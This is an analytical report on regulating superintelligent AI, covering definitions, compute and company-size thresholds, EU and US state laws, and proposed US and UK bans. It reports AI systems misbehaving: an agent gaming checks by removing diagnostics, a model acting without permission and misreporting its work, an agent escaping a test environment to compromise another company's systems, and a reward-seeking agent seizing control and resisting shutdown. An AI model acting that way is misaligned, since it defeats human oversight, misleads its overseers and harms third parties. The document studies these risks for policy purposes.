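# Regulating the Building, Training and Deployment of Superintelligent Machines

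## What superintelligent machines are and when relying on them is justified

Superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that exceeds human ability across most mental tasks. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines more intelligent than itself, as Business Today's *What is 'super intelligence'?* recounts, and a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "superintelligence" its present meaning. The term entered ordinary politics in the autumn of 2026, when the US president told federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" and two members of Congress campaigned for a bill to ban superintelligence. Governments have to decide what rules such machines need and at what stage the rules should begin. Those decisions depend largely on when people can reasonably entrust their money,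 their children's lessons or the running of a public office to a system that may do the work better than they can.

### Superintelligence, frontier models and agents

Definitions of superintelligence are similarly broad in scope but differ in how capable a system must be. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, refer to "general artificial intelligence greatly outstripping the cognitive capacities of humans". Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, requires only that AI systems generally outperform people in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, reserves the term for entities that surpass human cognition in every domain, so a system that fell short in one domain could meet Kolt's definition but not Chesterman's. The summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Senator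 Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, has the lowest threshold of the four and includes systems that only match people.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can stop being a frontier model within months, without changing, because competitors have overtaken it. Being a frontier model does not imply being better than people at anything in particular.

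An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, rather than only answering questions. If a physics simulation crashes, a chatbot can suggest what went wrong, while an agent can read the logs, change the settings and resubmit the job. Even an agent that is mediocre rather than superintelligent can do a lot of damage if it has wide access to a company's computers.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, presented GPT-6 Astra, which had just set a record on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the era of artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly human-level AI. The foundation that runs the test wrote the same day that it was not claiming that such AI had been achieved, as Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) reports.

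The mathematical evidence is harder to dismiss. In November Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* reported that an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude had improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was still unsolved at that point. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it, made with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof a day later.

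El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk declared on 22 November that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. It also reports the computer scientist Yann LeCun's reply that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun's examples are partly physical, so a definition based on mental tasks could exclude some of them. The stronger reason to doubt Musk's claim is that success in one field doesn't show broad ability. The proof is an extraordinary result, but in a field where a computer can check every step, and the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Outlook India cites, found that current systems still make basic errors in multi-step projects. There is no agreed threshold for superintelligence, so the dispute over whether any present system qualifies will probably continue even after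 AI systems set several more records.

The executive order of 29 September, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, requires agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" but for now gives it the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. That definition also covers much simpler software, so it doesn't settle which machines are superintelligent.

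### Construction, training and deployment

Laws can regulate a system at three stages. Construction means making specialised chips and building data centres, the warehouses of computers that large models need. In training, a developer uses those chips to process huge quantities of data until the model acquires its abilities. Deployment is the use of the model, which often begins inside the company before any customer sees it.

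Regulators can observe different things at each stage. A data centre is large, expensive and hard to hide, but its size reveals little about what its owner will train there. Dangerous or useful abilities appear during training, when a private company holds the evidence. Once the model is in use, regulators can observe how it behaves with real people and any accidents it causes.

In 2026, Bernie Sanders and other American lawmakers proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. Sanders then promoted a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and suspend advanced AI development until regulators set safety requirements, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* describes.

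### Trust and trustworthiness

A regulator needs to ask whether an AI system is trustworthy, though public debate tends to ask whether people trust it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property, and people can trust a system that isn't trustworthy. Fluent writing encourages people to trust a system whether or not its answers are right. A flattering name may have the same effect. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* suggests that the word could make users check answers less carefully, which is plausible, though the article offers no data.

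Reliance differs from trust because it is something people do. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots for health information, cites experiments in which a task's complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it. It also warns that lowering trust may lead people to avoid a system altogether instead of using it with better judgement. A campaign to make the public more trusting or more suspicious is therefore a poor way to improve how people use these systems. The better aim is appropriate reliance, which means that people rely on a system only where the evidence supports it.

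A technical specification from ISO and IEC, quoted in *Update Opacity* (2026), defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". A system that has always worked still does not meet this definition if nobody outside the company behind it can examine it. Reliability is narrower and means correct operation over time under expected conditions. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) builds on a proposal to treat trustworthiness as the capability to fulfil explicit commitments fixed in advance. Those commitments vary with the setting, so relying on a model may be justified for summarising a bank's correspondence but not for moving the bank's money.

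### Four conditions for relying on a system

Relying on an AI system for a task is justified when the system is competent at the task and pursues what its user asked for, when someone can notice and correct its errors, and when someone is accountable for the harm if it goes wrong.

Benchmarks measure competence, but competence does not guarantee that a machine meets the other conditions. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, imagines an agent told to rescue a failing physics simulation. It could loosen the error tolerance or remove the diagnostic that keeps reporting a problem. Either change might let the job finish but would hide a fault that the scientists needed to know about. A more capable agent could be worse here, because it is better at finding shortcuts whose harms show up late.

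On 28 September 2026 OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests. According to Infobae, the company's head of safety systems said the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. The unauthorised steps are a failure to pursue what the user asked for. The inaccurate reports are arguably more serious, because a supervisor who relies on the model's own account to find errors will miss the ones it leaves out.

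The Riemann proof shows correction at its best. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the Oxford mathematician James Maynard's observation that no human yet fully understands the argument. Mathematicians could still rely on it without trusting Claude, because two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement resembling it, and separate programs then checked the proof. But very few tasks can be checked this way. For a pension plan or a child's lesson, correction depends on a person with the time to look, the knowledge to see what is wrong and the power to stop it. That person becomes less able to correct the system as it surpasses them in ability, as a superintelligent machine would.

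On liability for harm, Kolt describes a company founder who sets a team of AI agents to work without supervision. One scrapes websites, perhaps in breach of their terms, another borrows from patents, and a third writes sales forecasts so optimistic that they may be fraudulent. The agents are not legal persons, and holding the founder liable for what they did on their own is not straightforward. Chesterman argues that making the agents legal persons would not help, because a manufacturer could then claim that the damages should be paid by a machine that owns nothing. He prefers traceable code, strict duties of oversight and a requirement that firms set money aside for potential harm.

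DeBardeleben adds that liability works differently for machines than for people. A human operator tempted to hide a fault knows that doing so may end their career. An agent has no career, and the penalty falls later on the firm that uses it. One objection is that nobody punishes an autopilot or a medical device either, and society holds the makers and users responsible. DeBardeleben grants that this is partly right, provided that the firm responds to its liability by putting controls in place before the agent acts. That seems right. Liability gives a company reasons to secure the other three conditions but cannot replace them.

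### When the arithmetic works and when it stops

Suppose a firm delegates a routine task to an agent. Each task gains the firm $200. The agent fails once in 1,000 times, and a failure costs $50,000. The expected loss on each task is the chance of failure multiplied by its cost:

0.001 × $50,000 = $50

Each delegated task gains the firm $200 and carries an expected loss of $50, so the firm comes out $150 ahead on average. Over 1,000 tasks, it collects about $200,000 and loses about $50,000 to one failure. It would break even if one task in 250 failed ($200 ÷ $50,000).

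Now suppose we know only that the failure rate is between one in 10,000 and one in 100. The expected loss is then between $5 and $500. The $200 gain falls within that range, so whether it exceeds the expected loss depends on the unknown rate. Testing narrows the range, but measuring the rate of a rare failure takes a great many trials, and a rate measured under expected conditions may not hold under others. DeBardeleben makes the general point that controls around an agent can make an assessed risk more governable but cannot make up for badly underestimating it.

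If 1,000 agents run on the same model, one hidden flaw may make them all fail on the same day. The expected loss per task could still be $50, but the firm would lose $50 million at once, which many firms could not pay.

The calculation also fails when harm is irreversible. It works when the gains from 999 good tasks outweigh the loss from one bad one, but if the bad one kills somebody, no later gain can compensate the person who died. Repetition then becomes a danger rather than a reassurance, because at a failure rate of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 tasks is about 63%.

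Governments routinely put a money value on lives when they design roads or approve medicines, and the method is sensible where the risk is well measured. But the decision to delegate then depends on the value chosen. If the harm is valued at $10 million, the $200 task is worth delegating only if the agent fails less than once in 50,000 times, which is much harder to demonstrate. Averaging gains and losses over many tasks also doesn't work where a single failure would end a firm, a government or a great many lives at once, because those who bore the loss would not be there to benefit from later successes.

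### Why regulation might have to come before the harm

The argument for regulating superintelligence in advance is over a decade old, and Altman, an early advocate, went on to lead a company trying to build it. His *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015) called on the US and all other governments to regulate the development of "superhuman machine intelligence", which he thought was probably still decades away. He wanted a new agency to watch for groups training such systems and have companies periodically show it their current capabilities. Beyond a certain point, he suggested, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network, submit parts of their code to outside review, and have a person approve each round of a program's self-improvement. He was not very hopeful that these safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors, because humans would be the weak link.

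In a paper they began in 2016, Bostrom and colleagues asked what anyone should want from policy if superintelligence is coming, whatever their politics. They looked for features of the situation that ought to move people with different values in the same direction, rather than picking one moral theory. For instance, a government lukewarm about foreign aid has much more reason to give once 0.1% of its income could provide everyone in the world with an excellent life. The paper groups the resulting criteria under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Efficiency covers both fast progress and safety, which can conflict. The paper also calls for little turbulence, which means avoiding both rules that legislators rush through and rules that lag behind the technology.

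The criterion most useful to a regulator concerns people who bear a risk they never agreed to. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would share the danger from superintelligence, so fairness requires that she also share the benefits. From this they derive a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for exposure to a risk, especially where full payment after the harm is impossible because the victim is dead or the culprit lacks the money. They caution that charging innovators for every risk they create, without crediting them for the wider benefits, could worsen incentives.

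Ordinary product law mostly acts after the harm, when a court awards damages to someone a product has injured. The prospect of paying damages makes companies more careful, and for a faulty toaster that is usually enough. This deterrent works less well when the victims cannot be compensated or the damages exceed what the company owns. Chesterman adds that negligence law presumes a chain of human causes, which weakens when a system acts in ways its makers did not predict.

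Harm may also occur before any sale. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models, one of them an internal research prototype, broke out of a test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in roughly 17,600 actions over several days, by DeBardeleben's account. Hugging Face was not a customer. A court could still award it damages, but a rule that applied only from the point of sale would not have covered the test.

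Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for legislation on 30 November 2026. It would require risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models and would let government block models it deems unsafe, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. It also suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor, which is similar to Altman's 2015 proposal that humans approve each round. Casar responded that AI too powerful for humans to control should be banned outright. Under either approach, regulators would have to act on a forecast, and if they wrongly predicted danger, they would keep a safe system from people it could have helped.

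## Deciding which models and companies the rules cover

A law that bans or licenses advanced AI, or only requires reports on it, has to define which models and companies it covers. "Superintelligence" is a poor legal threshold because experts disagree about whether any existing system qualifies. Lawmakers have turned to four other criteria: the compute used to train a model, its measured capability, the size of the company that built it, and how people use it.

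### Four kinds of threshold

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Its main advantage is that developers know roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, because they have to allocate chips in advance. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they should estimate the total at that point and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU's threshold. Compute has also predicted ability fairly well. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could follow the companies that were scaling up by tracking their resources, and could forecast roughly what each run would produce. A developer can stay below the threshold by finding a more efficient training method, which is legitimate, or by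 choosing a low estimate. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used almost 1.2 × 10^25.

Measured capability is closer to what the public cares about. A regulator might test whether a model can break into computer networks unaided, and cover it if it can. The EU's AI Act already uses capability as its underlying test, placing extra duties on developers whose models match or exceed the most advanced ones. A model that crosses the compute threshold is only presumed to belong in this group. Its developer can contest the presumption with benchmark results, but cannot argue that safeguards make a capable model exempt. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides.

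Capability tests give late results, though, because abilities emerge during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that a capability trigger discourages developers from looking for dangerous abilities, since a company that finds none has nothing to report. A developer could also submit a bare model for testing and then sell it with tools that make it far more capable.

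A regulator needs financial accounts, not laboratory tests, to apply a threshold based on company size. It can ask for a company's research budget before the year begins, but it learns the company's revenue only after the year ends. A developer might split itself into several smaller companies to stay below the threshold, so California adds together the revenue of all companies under common control. However, a laboratory that raises $5 billion from investors and sells nothing has no revenue, so it would not count as a large developer in California however much it spent on training.

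Rules based on type of use apply when someone uses a system in a sensitive field. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* lists critical infrastructure, employment, education and law enforcement among the EU's "high-risk" fields. The regulator has to find out how customers use a system, and often cannot know until they are already using it. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, amendments have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products. They also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so features that merely assist users will not automatically count as high-risk if their failure would not endanger health or safety. This gives developers a reason to describe a system as an assistant even when its user approves everything it proposes.

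Use-based rules can also cover more than anyone intended. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI decisions affecting people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Its definition of a decision was so broad that a firm advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chose who saw the ad. Yet the bill would have done little about a model that deceived its developer during training.

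### The lines in law

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have enacted thresholds for the most capable general-purpose models. Congress has not, although Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, noted in November 2026 that several federal bills were pending. The California figures below come from the enacted text, the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York figures come from the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the Illinois figures from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that Illinois counts later training toward its threshold and calls the three states' threshold definitions "materially identical".

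| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP (a presumption that developers can contest) | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Company test for the fuller duties | None | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, with affiliates | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, with affiliates |
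| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count towards the total | Count towards the total | Count, on Latham & Watkins' reading | Count towards the total |
| Applies from | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

California counts the operations used in the original training run together with those used in later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected set of data) and reinforcement learning (adjusting a model according to how well it scores on tasks). A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model, even though neither stage alone exceeds the threshold of 10^26. The law also covers developers that have begun a run and intend to exceed the threshold, so they cannot wait until training ends to find out whether the law applies.

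Under a separate EU rule, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach that level. The rule spares thousands of small firms from paperwork, but a modification that uses little compute can still remove a model's safeguards.

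None of these figures marks a known point of danger. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado traces the American figure to a 2023 Biden administration executive order, issued when no model on the market had crossed that threshold. The number was a guess about where the next generation of models would be.

### Estimating training compute

Outsiders can estimate the compute behind many language models from two numbers. One is the count of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the count of tokens, the fragments of words on which the developer trained it. The standard approximation is:

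compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations the chips perform for each parameter on each token. Running the model forwards takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

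6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but only 36% of the American one. The developer would have to notify the Commission, but the three state laws would not treat the model as a frontier model. To reach the American threshold of 10^26, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, also falls between the two thresholds. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR puts its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

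### What the estimate misses

During reinforcement learning a model may attempt the same problem many times, and the figure of 15 trillion tokens does not account for the compute those attempts use. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry estimates from 2025 that post-training, the work that follows the main run, took 10 to 20% of total training compute, and many observers expected the share to rise. At 20%, the model's true total would be 4.5 × 10^25 operations. The laws count post-training compute, but an outsider's estimate based on published parameters and tokens omits it. A regulator that relied on such an estimate would miss a developer that reached the American threshold by using another 6.4 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning.

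The laws themselves have a gap, because they count the compute used to train a model but not the compute it uses when it runs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering and does better when it has longer to think. If the 400-billion-parameter model is allowed to use 100,000 tokens on a problem instead of 1,000, it uses roughly 100 times as much compute and may solve a problem it couldn't solve before, but its training total is still 3.6 × 10^25. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. It almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed.

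Small models trained on the outputs of large ones, a technique called distillation, are even harder to catch. Distillation passes on much of a large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The Commission's guidelines do not count the compute used to train the large model, but developers must count the compute they use to generate private training data with it.

Suppose a developer uses the 400-billion-parameter model to generate 5 trillion tokens of training text, then trains a 20-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the small model takes another 6 × 10^23. The total of 4.6 × 10^24 is less than half the EU threshold and under 5% of the American one. The Commission also counts the compute used to generate discarded text, but the developer would cross the EU threshold only if it discarded more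 than half of the large model's output to get those 5 trillion tokens.

New York tried to close this gap. Its original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. Legislators dropped the clause in March 2026, when they adopted California's wording. Uniform rules are easier for companies to follow, but New York's original definition was better.

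### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that frontier AI law should apply mainly to large developers, regardless of which models they are building. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. In 2025 they estimated that five to ten American firms were at the frontier.

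Part of the case for company-based rules is that they are easier to administer. A legislator without technical training can follow a company's spending, which changes more slowly than training methods. Under a compute rule, regulators must decide whether repeated work counts twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether the law covers a more efficient successor designed by a covered model. The Commission has answered some such questions, but each jurisdiction may answer them differently. A company rule also avoids disputes over when an updated model becomes a new one, because the developer can report at regular intervals on everything it is training or using.

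The more persuasive part concerns dangers that do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that protect the company from its own models. A capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons might work alongside a weaker model that has that knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure of internal controls can make a safe product risky overnight. This seems a better comparison than medicine, because AI companies keep changing their systems after release, while a drug maker rarely does anything that makes a medicine more dangerous once it has left the factory.

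Developers might try to evade a spending threshold by dividing research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of SB 315, goes further and treats a group of persons "acting in concert" as one person.

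A small firm with a dangerous model is a more serious problem. If 30 people spent $20 million adapting a downloadable model until it could help a novice make a biological weapon, a company rule would not cover their firm, because its budget would be 2% of the proposed threshold. Its revenue would also be too low to trigger the state laws' fuller duties. The EU could act if the Commission learned of the model, because the Commission may designate a model below the compute line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

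Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous models behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty. California's legislature also acknowledged, in the findings of SB 53, that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

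The sample clause would cover a retailer that spends $1.5 billion a year on a general-purpose shopping assistant, even if the assistant is well behind the best models. It would not cover a company that spends the same amount on weather forecasting, because that company's models are not general-purpose. Whether the retailer's inclusion matters depends on what the rules require of it. An annual safety report would cost little compared with its research budget, but having to obtain a licence before each training run could delay a harmless product for months.

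Company size is therefore a sensible trigger for reporting duties but not for bans or licences, which need evidence about the particular model. The states' fuller duties apply only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so a company can escape them by staying below either one. For reporting, it would be better to cover developers that exceed either threshold, and to measure size by spending rather than revenue. New York previously counted developers as large if they had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models, until the amendment substituted revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes. Adding a power like the Commission's to designate individual models would give a regulator at least some way to cover small firms.

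### When the line goes stale

The number of models above a training compute threshold is the easiest sign to watch. According to Maldonado, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 operations in February 2025. Maldonado cites a projection by the research organisation Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will be above that threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A category meant for a few exceptional systems would then include many ordinary ones.

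A compute threshold that covers many models may be too low. To check whether it is too high, a regulator could test the best models below it each year on the same dangerous tasks as those above it. If the uncovered models do as well, compute no longer separates risky models from harmless ones. Smaller models can catch up quickly, as when OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months. In the EU, frequent successful challenges to a model's coverage would suggest that the threshold is too low, and frequent Commission designations of models below it would suggest that it is too high.

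Accidents are another source of evidence about which models the rules should cover, but California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents only when they involve frontier models. It encourages reports about other models but doesn't require them. The state is therefore least likely to hear about the accidents that would show its definition of a frontier model is too narrow.

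Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write a capability-based definition and update it regularly so that the category stays small. Updating is sensible, but keeping the category small is a doubtful aim. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to in 2030, even if 200 others are more advanced by then. The EU has the same difficulty because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models of the day. Before raising a threshold to exempt older models, a regulator should have evidence beyond their age that exempting them is safe, or evidence that society's defences have improved.

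The power to change the threshold also differs between jurisdictions. The Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act, without a new statute. In California the Department of Technology must recommend any changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Capability tests do badly on all three criteria, which helps to explain why compute is still used as a threshold despite its faults. The engrossed Illinois bill has a state agency recommend updates, but only from 2029.

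*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) argues that any compute threshold needs a mechanism for updating it, and LawAI, a legal research institute, has called for a capable body to regularly review which models a policy covers. An expert agency is best suited to do this, because a legislature may take a year to change a number and developers have an interest in where the threshold is set. The legislature should still define the harms that justify regulation and keep the power to overrule the agency. The agency should publish its evidence and give notice before changing a general threshold. It should also have a faster procedure for designating a single dangerous model, and the model's developer should have a right of appeal.

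Written criteria matter as much as speed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". Without written criteria, officials can respond to a new danger within days, but a developer cannot tell beforehand whether its model will be blocked, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat competing developers alike.

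## Choosing between a ban, a pause, a licence and disclosure

Once a law defines which models it covers, legislators have to decide what happens to a covered model if the regulator does nothing. A ban permanently forbids anyone from building it, while a pause does so temporarily. A licence makes the developer wait until an agency approves, and a disclosure rule lets the developer go ahead unless somebody stops them.

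These defaults matter because regulators are often slow. Suppose a developer files 400 pages about a new model, and an agency with six specialists needs eight months to read them. Under a licence, customers would wait eight months for a model that may be harmless, whereas disclosure would let the public use the model during those months, before the agency had found a worrying test result in the filing.

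| | Ban | Pause | Licence | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the regulator does nothing | Never allowed | Not yet allowed | Not allowed until approved | Allowed unless stopped |
| Trigger | The system fits a legal definition | The system crosses a threshold while the pause lasts | A developer wants to train or release a covered model | A developer or model crosses a threshold, or an incident occurs |
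| Who decides | The legislature, then whoever applies its definition | Whoever can declare the pause over | The licensing agency | The developer |
| Evidence required | Proof that the system fits the definition | Proof that the conditions for ending the pause exist, or none if it ends on a fixed date | The developer's proof that the model is safe enough | A published account of the developer's safety practices |
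| Way out | A new statute | A date or a condition | Approval, one model at a time | None needed |

### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would combine a permanent ban on superintelligence with an immediate pause on less capable "advanced" AI, which would later require a licence. According to Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the Senate bill (S. 5493) and the House bill (H.R. 10538) are both in committee.

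Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence between announcing their bill and introducing it. Their summary of 3 September covered systems that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Their later release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds human performance "across most domains". A system that only matched typical professionals at law, medicine and programming could have met the earlier definition but would not meet the later one.

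The difference could have affected a real product, GPT-6 Astra. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president said Astra might count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the first definition might have made Astra illegal, while the second would have required prosecutors to show that it was better than people at most things.

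Both versions include an alternative test, which covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The introduced bill adds humanity's destruction. A system could meet this test while being worse than people at most tasks if it were extraordinarily good at hacking and virology. The alternative test is closer to what the sponsors fear but harder to apply, because nobody can safely run an experiment to find out whether a system meets it.

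The bill may be broadest in its treatment of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions, and that Casar described the bill as banning systems that display them. Developers have good reason to worry about the word "deceive", because a strict reading could cover an ordinary chatbot that invents a reference. Whether GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports of its own work would count depends on whether the law requires intent.

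The pause has a simpler trigger. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill's section-by-section summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. That is roughly the EU's threshold and a tenth of the one in the American state laws, so developers would have to stop further work even on models no bigger than Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in 2024.

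The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

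Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could individuals with no connection to a company. The word "recklessly" protects an engineer who had no reason to suspect that a model would cross the legal threshold. Companies could be forced to dissolve and permanently cease business, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). That would be a severe deterrent, but it might also make a company reluctant to tell the department that a model in its laboratory was more capable than expected. A safe harbour for developers that stop work and report promptly would help.

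### The British alternative

British legislators proposed a ban in the same month. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links both countries' bills to fears that powerful systems will escape human control. The non-profit ControlAI wrote Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill.

According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities as they do their work. The definition does not compare machines with people, so a machine that was superhuman at chess, poetry and protein folding would be legal if it posed no such threat. A fairly narrow hacking system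 might be illegal if it could shut down police communications across the country.

A definition based on a system's capacity for damage describes the danger better than any comparison with human ability, and it avoids the argument about whether superintelligence has arrived. But that capacity depends on what the system can access and how well others have defended themselves. An unchanged model could come under the definition overnight because someone discovered a flaw in the government's software, which its developer would struggle to predict.

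In the Sanders-Casar bill, "precursors" are dangerous abilities of a system, while in Sobel's British bill they are resources or inputs that somebody could use to develop superintelligence. The British government would monitor and restrict these, which would let it act before training began.

*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban, and that the government replied that it was not the right approach. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the debate on its general principles, for 13 November 2026. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to progress much further because private members' bills rarely become law and this one lacked the government's backing.

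### Why testing might not be enough

Dangerous products are usually legal if they pass a test, so supporters of a ban need to explain why a superintelligent machine should be different. *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024 by Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues, makes the most careful case for treating it differently. It covers long-term planning agents, which are systems that choose plans by estimating how well each one would serve a goal over a long period.

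Suppose a developer trains an agent to maximise a reward, such as a score that people give for good work and can withhold. An agent that plans far better than its supervisors could work out that the surest way to keep getting the reward is to take control of how it is awarded and then stop anyone from interfering. It need not hate anybody or want power for its own sake. Other long-term goals create a similar incentive, because an agent that is switched off can achieve almost none of them.

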